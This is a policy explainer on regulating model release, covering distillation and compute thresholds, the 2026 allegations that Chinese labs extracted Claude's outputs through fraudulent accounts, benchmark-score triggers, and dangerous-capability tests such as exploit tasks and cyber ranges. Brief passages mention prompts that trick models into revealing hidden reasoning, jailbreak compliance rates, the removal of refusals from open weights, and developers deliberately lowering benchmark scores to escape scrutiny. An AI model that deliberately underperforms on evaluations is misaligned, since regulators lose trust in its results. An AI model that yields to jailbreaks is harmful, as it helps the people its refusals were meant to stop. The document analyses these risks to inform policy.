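Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Training minimises the loss

L = −Σ q_i log p_i

where q_i is the teacher's probability for token i, p_i is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. A student that gives 60%, 30% and 10% has a loss of 0.60. The loss falls to its minimum of 0.38 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

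An ordinary training text would show the student only the word Canberra. The teacher's probabilities also show that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne. Developers often flatten these probabilities first by dividing the raw scores they are computed from by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 69% for Canberra, 21% for Sydney and 10% for Melbourne, so the student learns more from the unlikely tokens.

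This method needs the teacher's full list of probabilities, which for DeepSeek-V3 means 129,280 numbers per token. Anyone can compute the list for an open-weight teacher, but companies with closed models usually return only text, or text with the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Distillation from a closed model therefore mostly uses its written answers. The developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, throws out the bad answers and trains the student to predict the rest. The loss for each token is −log p_y, where y is the token the teacher wrote. If the teacher answers the same prompt many times, it writes Canberra about 90% of the time, so the average loss is the same as in the first formula, but it takes more examples to convey the same information.

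Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that "synthetic data" would be a better name for this second method, but most people now call both methods distillation.

Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn the steps as well as the result, so many American developers hide their models' reasoning. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes prompts that trick a model into revealing its hidden reasoning. A developer can also use a stronger model to clean training data or to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. If the teacher only grades, the student may never train on text the teacher wrote.

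### Counting the student's compute

Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the American threshold. It then trains a student with 8 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens, including 20 billion generated by the teacher. By the 6ND formula, the student's training takes about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the teacher's. If the teacher uses 200 billion parameters per token, generating its 20 billion tokens takes another 8 × 10^21 FLOP. Generating those tokens and training the student therefore takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fiftieth of the EU threshold.

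A developer can make the student's compute look smaller still by starting from an existing model and counting only the last training run. In January 2025, DeepSeek made its best-known students by taking open-weight models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, and training them further on about 800,000 examples, most of them answers from its reasoning model R1. Epoch AI estimates that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and the table uses that figure for the 32-billion-parameter student.

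| Step | Estimated compute in FLOP |
|---|---|
| R1 writes 4 billion tokens | 3 × 10^20 |
| The student trains on them once | 8 × 10^20 |
| Alibaba pre-trains the student's base model | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek trains R1 | 4 × 10^24 |

The distillation run took about one five-thousandth of the compute used for R1. But with the base model's pre-training included, the student took nearly as much compute as its teacher, assuming that Alibaba used as many tokens for the base model as for Qwen2.5-72B. Much of the apparent saving came from Alibaba's earlier pre-training, which a cumulative compute count would include.

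### What the R1 students could do

The student models scored well for their size. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils; MATH, a set of competition problems; and GPQA, the test of difficult science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
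| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The conclusion depends on the test. The 7-billion-parameter student is less than five points behind R1 on MATH but 22 points behind on GPQA, where the smallest student scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH.

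Broader comparisons suggest smaller savings. Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation alongside other methods, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on distillation's contribution. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from larger ones, and the mini models may have several times fewer parameters. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks.

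From this evidence, Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation makes training several times more efficient across a broad range of abilities, but not enough to close a tenfold gap in compute. If the gain is fivefold, a student could match a 10^26 FLOP model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold but above the European one. A student of a 3 × 10^25 FLOP model would need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both. The 8-billion-parameter student in the earlier example is much less likely to match its teacher across the same range of abilities. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher did so.

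### Narrow skills, broad knowledge and long tasks

Small student models lose factual knowledge most clearly. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of recall, which fits Li's finding that knowledge of obscure facts rises with parameter count. A developer can choose distillation prompts that resemble popular benchmarks, which makes the student seem more broadly capable than it is.

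The ability to do long tasks is harder to transfer through written answers alone, because a student model that copies successful solutions gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Epoch AI, citing the researcher Nathan Lambert, says that reasoning across many kinds of task typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning as well. A teacher model can grade the student's attempts, but the developer still has to build the practice environments and pay for the training runs. CNAS says the value of this grading probably differs a lot between problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve and those that take 10 million, so results from short problems may not apply to long ones.

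Published results mostly cover mathematics, science and ordinary programming, so the evidence on dangerous capabilities is indirect. Cyber skills seem likely to transfer fairly well, because they overlap with programming and a developer can run an exploit to check whether it works before training on it. Biological assistance depends more on obscure knowledge, and a closed teacher that refuses weapons questions provides few answers to copy. An open-weight teacher offers less protection, because the person distilling it can remove its refusals first.

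The teacher's safeguards may not transfer either. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep them. Some circumstantial evidence supports this. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, American government testers found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under common jailbreaks, against 8% for American reference models. But the gap could instead reflect how much safety training DeepSeek did.

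### The extraction dispute of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies used resellers. According to Anthropic, one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

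The alleged campaigns used several of the methods described above. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer and to act as a grader for reinforcement learning. MiniMax concentrated on programming and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

OpenAI had made a similar accusation on 12 February, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts but did not name the company responsible. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the American companies regard this as a breach of their terms of service because the aim was to train competing models.

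Anthropic says it identified the three companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Its post includes neither the logs nor a response from the accused companies, so readers cannot check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips. The reports from OpenAI and Google make it more credible that such extraction happens, but they don't confirm Anthropic's counts.

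CNAS cites an estimate by Lambert that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It argues that, even divided among three companies, this was orders of magnitude more than the 6.4 billion tokens of R1's supervised fine-tuning data. An equal split would give each company about 8 to 21 times as many tokens as R1's dataset, but the actual split was far from equal. If exchanges averaged the same number of tokens for each company, DeepSeek's share would be about 1.4 to 3.8 billion, less than R1's dataset. These figures suggest that the exchanges could have contributed a lot to MiniMax's training but much less to DeepSeek's.

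### How much of China's progress it explains

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in July that distillation cannot make Chinese models equal to American ones but can bring them within a few months, Hindustan Times reports. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, according to the Manhattan Institute. K3's estimated compute is below the American threshold, but the model is weak evidence that distillation can carry frontier capability under it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only in June and Moonshot released K3 in July, so Fable's outputs could hardly have affected more than the last stage of K3's training.

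*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view to Amodei's. It accepts that a frontier model's outputs give a student model a good start in reasoning, but says they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress and that losing them would not hamper the laboratories much. Chan, in written testimony to the House select committee on China, likewise said that the distillation campaigns "do not fully explain" the progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, written after visits to most of the leading Chinese laboratories, including the three accused, predicts that a cut-off would be a temporary setback for some of them.

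CNAS thinks distillation matters a great deal, partly because companies in a fiercely competitive market would not otherwise spend so much on it. Their spending shows that they expected a benefit, but not how large it was. CNAS concedes that measuring the benefit directly would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is inconclusive. Chinese models are closer to American ones on programming tests than on abstract puzzles, but this could result from distillation or from the companies' own priorities.

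Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold gain is still the most careful one, and a gain of that size is large enough to matter for a compute threshold even if most of China's progress comes from elsewhere. A ban on extraction would not remove the gain, because a developer can distil a strong open-weight model without opening an account. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that developers who use such models as teachers don't need outputs from Claude or GPT.

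### New York's clause and its repeal

New York is the clearest case of a legislature including distillation in its definition of a regulated model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, covered models above its main threshold and any model a developer distilled from one of them, if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million.

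The $5 million floor would have exempted most small students. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the 8-billion-parameter student in the earlier example would have cost about $130,000. The Act counted only the cost of a model's "final training run", so the developer of a student like DeepSeek's might have argued that only the distillation run counted, which cost about $540 at the same price.

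The definition of distillation had gaps too. It covered supervised learning in which a larger model or its outputs train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer that used the teacher only as a grader for reinforcement learning could argue that this was not supervised learning. A model distilled from another distilled model would also have fallen outside the definition, because the teacher itself had to meet the 10^26 and $100 million conditions. A regulator could not tell whether the capabilities were similar without testing both models.

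Governor Hochul signed the amended act on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendments removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million condition. The new definition, in the bill from the New York State Senate (2026), follows California's SB 53 in counting the original training run and any material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. That would include pre-training a student's base model. It would not normally include the teacher's training, because the developer uses the teacher to train the student without modifying the teacher.

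### Counting the data or counting the teacher

The EU AI Act counts synthetic data generation towards training compute under Recital 111. This includes the compute used to write the training examples, but that amount is small. Even if all 400 billion tokens in Lambert's upper estimate had gone to one student, and Claude used 100 billion parameters per token (Anthropic has not published the number), writing them would have taken about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the EU threshold. The student's developer could not calculate the figure exactly, because it would not know the size of a closed teacher.

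The recital does not mention the compute used to train the teacher. A company could therefore train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and publish a student below the threshold. A regulator might argue that the teacher's compute should count because the company trained the teacher to improve the student, but the wording does not settle this.

Pistillo and Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose two remedies. A government could apply the threshold's legal duties to every student model whose teacher exceeds it, even if the company keeps the teacher secret. Or it could divide the threshold by the factor by which distillation reduces compute. They estimate that factor at up to about ten, which would lower the American threshold to 10^25 FLOP and the European one to 10^24 for distilled models.

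The tenfold figure is rough. Some of the paper's examples compare model sizes rather than compute, and several involve language models from before 2021. One chart shows distilled models matching others with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving, while another example gives a 50-fold saving. The paper acknowledges that the studies behind its estimates were not designed to measure such savings.

The table applies each approach to the 8-billion-parameter student with a 2 × 10^26 FLOP teacher and to DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter R1 student.

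| Approach | 8-billion-parameter student | R1 student |
|---|---|---|
| New York's original clause | Not covered; cost too low | Not covered; R1 below 10^26 |
| New York as amended, and California | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU, including synthetic data | Not covered | Not covered |
| Pistillo and Villalobos: cover students of large teachers | Covered | Not covered |
| Pistillo and Villalobos: lower the threshold tenfold | Not covered | Covered in the EU only |

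A rule covering every student of a large teacher would close the gap most directly, but it sets no minimum size, so it would apply even to a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained only to sort emails. Regulators would also need to know which model was the teacher, and a company that extracted another's outputs through false accounts has a strong reason to hide this. With a lower threshold for distilled models, regulators wouldn't need to identify the teacher, but they would still have to decide how much distilled data makes a student "distilled". If any amount is enough, the lower threshold could soon apply to most new models.

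### Ordinary uses

Developers routinely distil their own models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, lists the usual reasons: a smaller model can run on a phone, costs less to use, responds faster and can specialise in one task. OpenAI sells its customers tools for distilling its models. Anthropic has complained about extraction but calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method".

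Companies also learn lawfully from other companies' open weights. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American company that used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of fine-tuning its Inkling model. In a July 2026 open letter, companies including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Meta defended distillation as a standard technique and asked policymakers to target only direct misappropriation. Amodei, whose company did not sign, called for a ban on "industrial-scale distillation operations". H.R. 8283, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April, is closer to his position. It would direct the government to identify and punish unauthorised extraction by foreign entities.

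A release rule should not depend on whether the developer had permission to use the teacher model. A student model that learned to write exploits from a licensed teacher could do as much harm as one that learned through a stolen account. A law against unauthorized extraction might protect American companies and slow their rivals, but it would still allow developers to publish the weights of a student trained with permission.

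*New York's RAISE Act* (Eden, 2026) objects that the state's distillation clause would trap start-ups. Eden imagines a company with $30 million in capital that has spent $5 million on distillation and must write safety protocols for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people. The Act's original text does not support this example, because its duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The objection would be much stronger against Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal, which would cover every student of a large teacher and has no exemption for developers that have spent less.

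A minimum student size or a short first round of tests would spare most of these companies while still covering a large student of a frontier model. There is also less reason to restrict a student when its teacher's weights are already public, though the student may run on cheaper hardware.

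## Could general benchmark scores serve as the trigger?

General benchmarks test the finished model, so they measure what a model distilled from a frontier model can do, even if its training took little compute. For example, a trigger based on coding scores would have covered Kimi K3, while a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not have. These tests are also fairly cheap, and most developers already run them to advertise their models.

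### Proposals that use test scores

The Center for AI Policy (2023), a Washington advocacy organisation, wanted the US government to license frontier models. One of its criteria was a score of 70% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that dozens of fine-tuned Llama 2 models already scored above 70% and were "laughably far from threats". The Center replied that it had deliberately set the threshold well below the point of catastrophe, because the government could refuse models that met it but would not necessarily do so.

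In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy published a complete draft law for Congress that would have created a federal agency to regulate advanced AI (*Release*, 2024). According to *RTFB* (2024), a clause-by-clause review by the blogger thezvi, a developer whose final training run used at least 10^24 FLOP would have had to test the model every month. If the model reached 80% on any benchmark on an official list, the developer would have had to stop training and apply for permits, including separate ones to hold the weights and to deploy the model.

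The draft required officials to weigh the benefits of open-source models against the difficulty of removing a dangerous one from the market, and ruled out automatic decisions. But thezvi argues that an open-weight model could not meet most of the deployment criteria, such as tracing its use and shutting it down if necessary. A score of 80% could therefore have come close to a ban on publishing such a model.

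The draft also lost much of the advantage of testing ability directly, because it initially treated any model below 10^24 FLOP as low concern. The 8-billion-parameter student in the distillation example, trained with about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, would have been exempt regardless of its score. The Center for AI Policy (2025) announced that its next bill would exempt developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, and the announcement does not mention test scores.

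The EU AI Act already includes benchmarks among its Annex XIII criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk. According to a recital, the benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, but the Act names no test or pass mark. In 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published studies by outside experts on how to fill such gaps. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, from the same project, proposes scoring models in four areas of ability, including comprehension and quantitative reasoning, to decide whether they count as general-purpose at all.

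In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) address the higher threshold, at which a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. They propose combining several benchmarks into one score and comparing it with a reference model's score. Their study does not represent the Commission's position, and they leave open whether the method is suitable for classifying systemic risk.

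### How a composite score works

A composite index combines the results of several tests into one number. Hobbhahn and colleagues start with a table of more than 30 models and their scores on four benchmarks. They standardise each score by subtracting the benchmark's average and dividing by its spread, so that a test with widely scattered results does not dominate. Then they use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum along which the models differ most. The composite score is

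score = Σ w_i (x_i − m_i) / s_i

where x_i is the model's result on benchmark i, m_i is the average result, s_i is the spread and w_i is the weight from the analysis. Because the averages and spreads are fixed, the formula reduces to one multiplier for each benchmark and a constant of −5.25. The table applies it to an invented model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Multiplier | Example result | Contribution |
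|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 | 70% | 1.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 3.27 | 50% | 1.64 |
| MATH level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 2.30 | 60% | 1.38 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 1.98 | 90% | 1.78 |

The contributions add up to 6.62, and subtracting 5.25 leaves a score of 1.37. Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustrative reference model. It scores 0.99, so the invented model would be above the line.

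They suggest testing in stages so that weaker models don't need the full set of tests. In their illustration, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The others take GPQA Diamond, with a floor of 40%, and MATH level 5, with a floor of 45%. Only models that clear those floors take the more expensive tests, which would include long programming tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 would clear the GPQA floor with its score of 49%, but it would fall below every general compute threshold in force.

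Testing in stages saves money but makes the threshold easier to avoid. The invented model would have to lose about 12 points on GPQA Diamond to bring its composite score below GPT-4o's. To fail the first stage, it would have to lose only slightly more than 5 points on MMLU-Pro, by missing about one in 13 of the questions it would otherwise answer correctly.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a different method, the one Ho and colleagues used to estimate algorithmic progress. It gives each benchmark a difficulty, d, and each model a capability, K, and fits them so that the model's expected result is

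result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(K − d)))

where a is how sharply results rise with capability. Values of K stay comparable across different tests as long as enough models link those tests together.

That is an advantage for a legal threshold. A score of 0.99 on the JRC composite applies only to those four benchmarks, so a regulator that replaced one of them would have to recalculate the threshold. On a scale like Epoch's, the regulator could drop an old test, add a harder one and keep the same value of K as the threshold. But if a law adopted Epoch's own index, a private organisation's choice of tests would partly determine which models the law covered.

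### General ability and dangerous knowledge

A general score can work as the trigger for a release rule only if it rises with dangerous abilities. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this on 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* (2024). They built a general capability score from 12 benchmarks, again with principal component analysis, and compared it with results on WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

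The correlation was 0.88 for biology, 0.86 for cybersecurity and 0.81 for chemistry. (Ren and colleagues report these as negative numbers because they reversed the scoring so that a higher score meant a safer model.) For comparison, they cite a correlation of about 0.82 between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college-entrance exams.

They used Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the models in two rankings:

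ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. For 26 models, a correlation of 0.88 implies that a model's places typically differ by about four. That is good enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but it leaves a lot of room for error among models close to a threshold.

The 26 models also ranged from a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which has more than 100 billion. Models that different would rank in roughly the same order on most tests. The correlation is probably weaker among models of similar strength, where a regulator has to set the threshold.

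In the same study, training compute tracked dangerous knowledge about as well as the general score did. It correlated at 0.91 with biological knowledge, 0.83 with chemical knowledge and 0.86 with cyber knowledge, though Ren and colleagues had compute estimates for only 21 of the models. A regulator in 2024 would therefore have gained little by replacing a compute threshold with general benchmarks. The gain should be larger now, because distillation and reinforcement learning have weakened the link between compute and ability, but the study predates most of that change.

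More recent evidence shows where general scores can mislead. Li found that recall of obscure facts has barely improved among models of the same size, so a composite score weighted heavily toward mathematics and reasoning could rise while knowledge of obscure biology stays the same. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by more in cyber abilities than in general ability, so a general score may make an open-weight model look closer to the cyber frontier than it is.

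A developer can also deliberately change a model's hazardous abilities separately from its general ones. WMDP is partly meant to measure how well developers remove hazardous knowledge, and a model that has lost this knowledge but kept its other abilities would still cross a general threshold. Conversely, someone could fine-tune a mediocre model on exploits and make it hazardous while it stays below the threshold. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) argues for this reason that a model can be behind the frontier in general ability and still help with a cyberattack.

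Ren and colleagues found weakly negative correlations, from −0.28 to −0.43, between general ability and resistance to three kinds of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. This matters less for open weights than for a closed service, since users who have the weights can remove the refusals anyway.

### Tests that stop telling models apart

In July 2025, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and the best model at the time solved about 5% of them. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). That rise took 14 months, while the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft would have reviewed its thresholds once a year.

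Hobbhahn and colleagues propose updating their set of benchmarks every six months and counting a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the maximum. That rule works badly for a short test. Each of FrontierMath's 43 problems is worth about 2.3 points, so the test would count as saturated only if all three models solved every problem. They also thought that one of their own selected benchmarks, HumanEval, might already be too saturated to separate frontier models by May 2025.

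Saturation is most harmful to a rule meant to identify the best models. A release rule needs a test that separates models near the dangerous level. If the threshold is 60%, it doesn't matter whether the strongest models all score 98%. But a regulator that later finds the threshold too low cannot raise it much on a test that nearly every new model passes.

Errors in the test can also lower the highest score a good model can get. Epoch's correction of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, from the news site The Decoder, reports that OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct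 solutions. That is about 82 of the 500 tasks, so a model that solved everything correctly could score as low as 84%.

The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks during training. This contamination raises scores without raising ability to match, so a release trigger would select some models unnecessarily. That would usually harm the public less than missing a dangerous model, and it would give developers a reason to keep test questions out of their training data.

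Hobbhahn and colleagues included a subset of SWE-bench Verified in their proposed basket. They prefer public benchmarks because developers can check their own models, but publication makes contamination more likely. They also suggest hidden questions that the regulator could run itself. A developer could estimate its score in advance with the public questions, and the hidden ones could determine the official result.

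### One model with two scores

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the model received two scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model works out unfamiliar interactive puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The second harness used features designed by OpenAI to manage which information stays available to the model during a long task. If a law had set the threshold at 80%, the choice of harness would have determined whether Astra reached it.

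A law needs a fixed test set-up so that developers know how to comply and regulators can compare models. Hobbhahn and colleagues would specify one in detail. For example, a model would answer the GPQA Diamond questions without seeing worked examples, and its official result would be the average of three runs. For programming tasks, it would get a command line, a way to run Python code and an editing tool. They explicitly do not try to bring out each model's best performance, because they only need to compare models.

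A score from a standard harness is less suitable for decisions about open weights, because people who download a model can choose their own harness. When two harnesses give different scores, the higher one is closer to what the release would make possible. The standard score is still useful for comparisons, but a release rule should also take account of the best result the developer or an outside tester has obtained.

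Short tests add random error. To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would use only 50 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks. A model that could solve half of all such tasks would score between about 36% and 64% on a random set of 50 in 95 out of 100 cases. Whether a model reached a 55% threshold on that test would therefore depend heavily on luck.

### Top-ten lists and other relative lines

China's draft export rules would restrict models ranked in the global top ten. They would restrict ten models even if none could help with an attack, and if 30 could, they would miss at least 20. The tenth model would also have the same rank whether it was barely better than the eleventh or far more dangerous.

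The draft names no ranking organisation, and ChinaTalk points out that such organisations often disagree because they use different tests and combine them differently. A top-ten place on any single measure, even a narrow one, could be enough to bring a model under the rule. If officials accepted five measures from each of four organisations, the resulting 20 lists could cover anywhere from ten to 200 models, depending on how much they overlapped. The measure based on worldwide use could bring in a weak model that is popular because it is cheap.

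Whether a developer could legally export a model would also depend on what its competitors release. A company whose model ranked tenth could wait for a rival to release a better one, then export its own model unchanged once it had dropped to eleventh. A trigger based on rank therefore suits a rule meant to protect a technological lead better than one meant to prevent misuse.

A model's rank could serve as a rough measure of marginal risk only if people can download the models ranked above it, since a model adds less danger when ten better ones are already available. Ten stronger closed models would push an open-weight model out of the top ten, but their developers can still block users who try to build weapons with them. A ranking of open-weight models alone would be closer to marginal risk, though ten models would always meet the trigger under either ranking.

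A commenter on the 2023 proposal from the Center for AI Policy suggested setting the threshold at a percentage of the best existing score instead. On ARC-AGI-3, the best model scored 0.5% in March 2026, so a threshold at 90% of the best score would have been 0.45%. After Astra's standard result in September, the threshold would have risen to 56.4%. The March threshold would have covered a model that could do almost nothing on the test. On a nearly saturated test, most new models would be above the threshold.

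An early version of California's SB 1047 also used a relative threshold. *New state agency would be required to certify AI models*, a press release from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, describes a rule requiring certification for models that outperformed those already subject to it. The JRC composite would also be relative, because Hobbhahn and colleagues would update its threshold as the most advanced models improve. Like a relative compute threshold, it could therefore stop covering a model that is still dangerous.

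### Reasons to score high and reasons to score low

Companies normally want high benchmark scores because customers and investors look at leaderboards, but a legal ceiling on scores gives them a reason to score lower. Chamber of Progress objected that California's relative threshold would encourage new companies "not to outperform old models".

Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage companies from deliberately underperforming, since a low score suggests a poor product. General benchmarks have this advantage over tests of dangerous abilities, whose results few companies would use in advertising. The strength of this incentive depends on what happens to models that score above the threshold. A company would be unlikely to give up a place on a leaderboard to avoid a few weeks of testing, but it might if a high score meant that it could not publish the model at all.

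A company might also report a low score to the regulator and a high one to customers. The regulator could compare the two. Hobbhahn and colleagues would give the regulator's own result priority if it got much better performance with the methods the company claimed to have used. They would also forbid companies to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower a score. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft made it a misdemeanour to sabotage a benchmark score to escape scrutiny. thezvi thought it should be a felony, because doing so amounts to lying on a permit application.

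### A benchmark trigger that could last

A benchmark trigger is more likely to last if it uses a scale like Epoch's, which lets the regulator replace old tests without changing the threshold. The threshold should be a fixed level of capability, because a percentage on one test goes out of date and a cutoff based on rank always catches some model. A regulator could set it at the level of the weakest model that has given material help in a dangerous-capability test, minus a margin for measurement error and for what users could add by fine-tuning. It would lower the threshold if testers later found the same danger in a weaker model.

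The overall score would need to be supplemented with separate scores for fields such as biology and programming, and a high score in any one field would be enough to select the model. Otherwise, poor results in history or mathematics could hide an unusual ability to find software flaws. The regulator or an independent tester would run hidden questions on the exact weights the developer plans to publish. They would use both a standard harness and the strongest one available, and count the higher score. Each test would need enough questions to keep random error small.

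Vanschoren suggests a second trigger based on safety benchmarks, so that a model with a modest general score could still qualify because of a specific harmful tendency. Many safety benchmarks, including AI Luminate, a set of tests from the industry group MLCommons, measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so a good result on these benchmarks is weak evidence that the model is safe, but a test of hazardous knowledge remains relevant.

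This design would cost more than the JRC proposal, which treats a benchmark as too expensive if it costs more than about $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. Unlike a compute threshold, the scale would let a regulator compare a new model with existing open-weight models. If the new model is no better than them, either overall or in any dangerous field, publishing it probably adds little risk, but its overall score is a poor reason to allow its release if it is well ahead in biology.

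## How does a dangerous-capability test become a release rule?

To turn a dangerous-capability test into a release rule, a developer or regulator has to specify which harm the test concerns, how much help a model must give before that harm becomes much more likely, and which test score indicates that much help. How far the score can be trusted depends on the kind of test, because some tests resemble the work of causing the harm much more closely than others.

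### From written questions to human trials

Question sets are the cheapest tests. A model answers written questions, such as why an experiment failed, and a program or an expert marks the answers. If the model performs as well as it can, a low score is fairly good evidence that it lacks the knowledge. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, because someone would still have to apply the knowledge with real equipment.

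In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses one called ExploitBench. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score depends on what the exploit achieves, from a simple crash to running the attacker's own code, so an answer that only sounds expert gets no points. But the model starts with a known flaw, while a real attacker would also have to find a target that still has it.

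Cyber ranges test longer attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses one called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and has to plan and carry out the rest of the attack alone. The range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that completes it can probably attack a small, badly protected network but might fail against a well-defended one, such as a bank's.

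A human uplift trial measures whether a model makes people more capable. Researchers assign volunteers at random to work with or without the model, then compare how many succeed. These trials take months and need many participants, so few developers could run one before every release.

| Test | What a high result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model has relevant knowledge | Whether anyone could act on it |
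| Agent task | The model can carry out one difficult step | Whether it could complete a whole attack |
| Cyber range | The model can link many steps together | Whether it would succeed against active defenders |
| Human uplift trial | The model makes people more successful | Whether malicious users would gain as much as volunteers |

(Small models trained on biological sequences mostly don't converse, so they need tests of another kind.)

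### A trial with 153 novices

*Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered 43.8% of practical questions about virus laboratory work. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. One might expect a novice with such a model to do far better in a laboratory than a novice without one.

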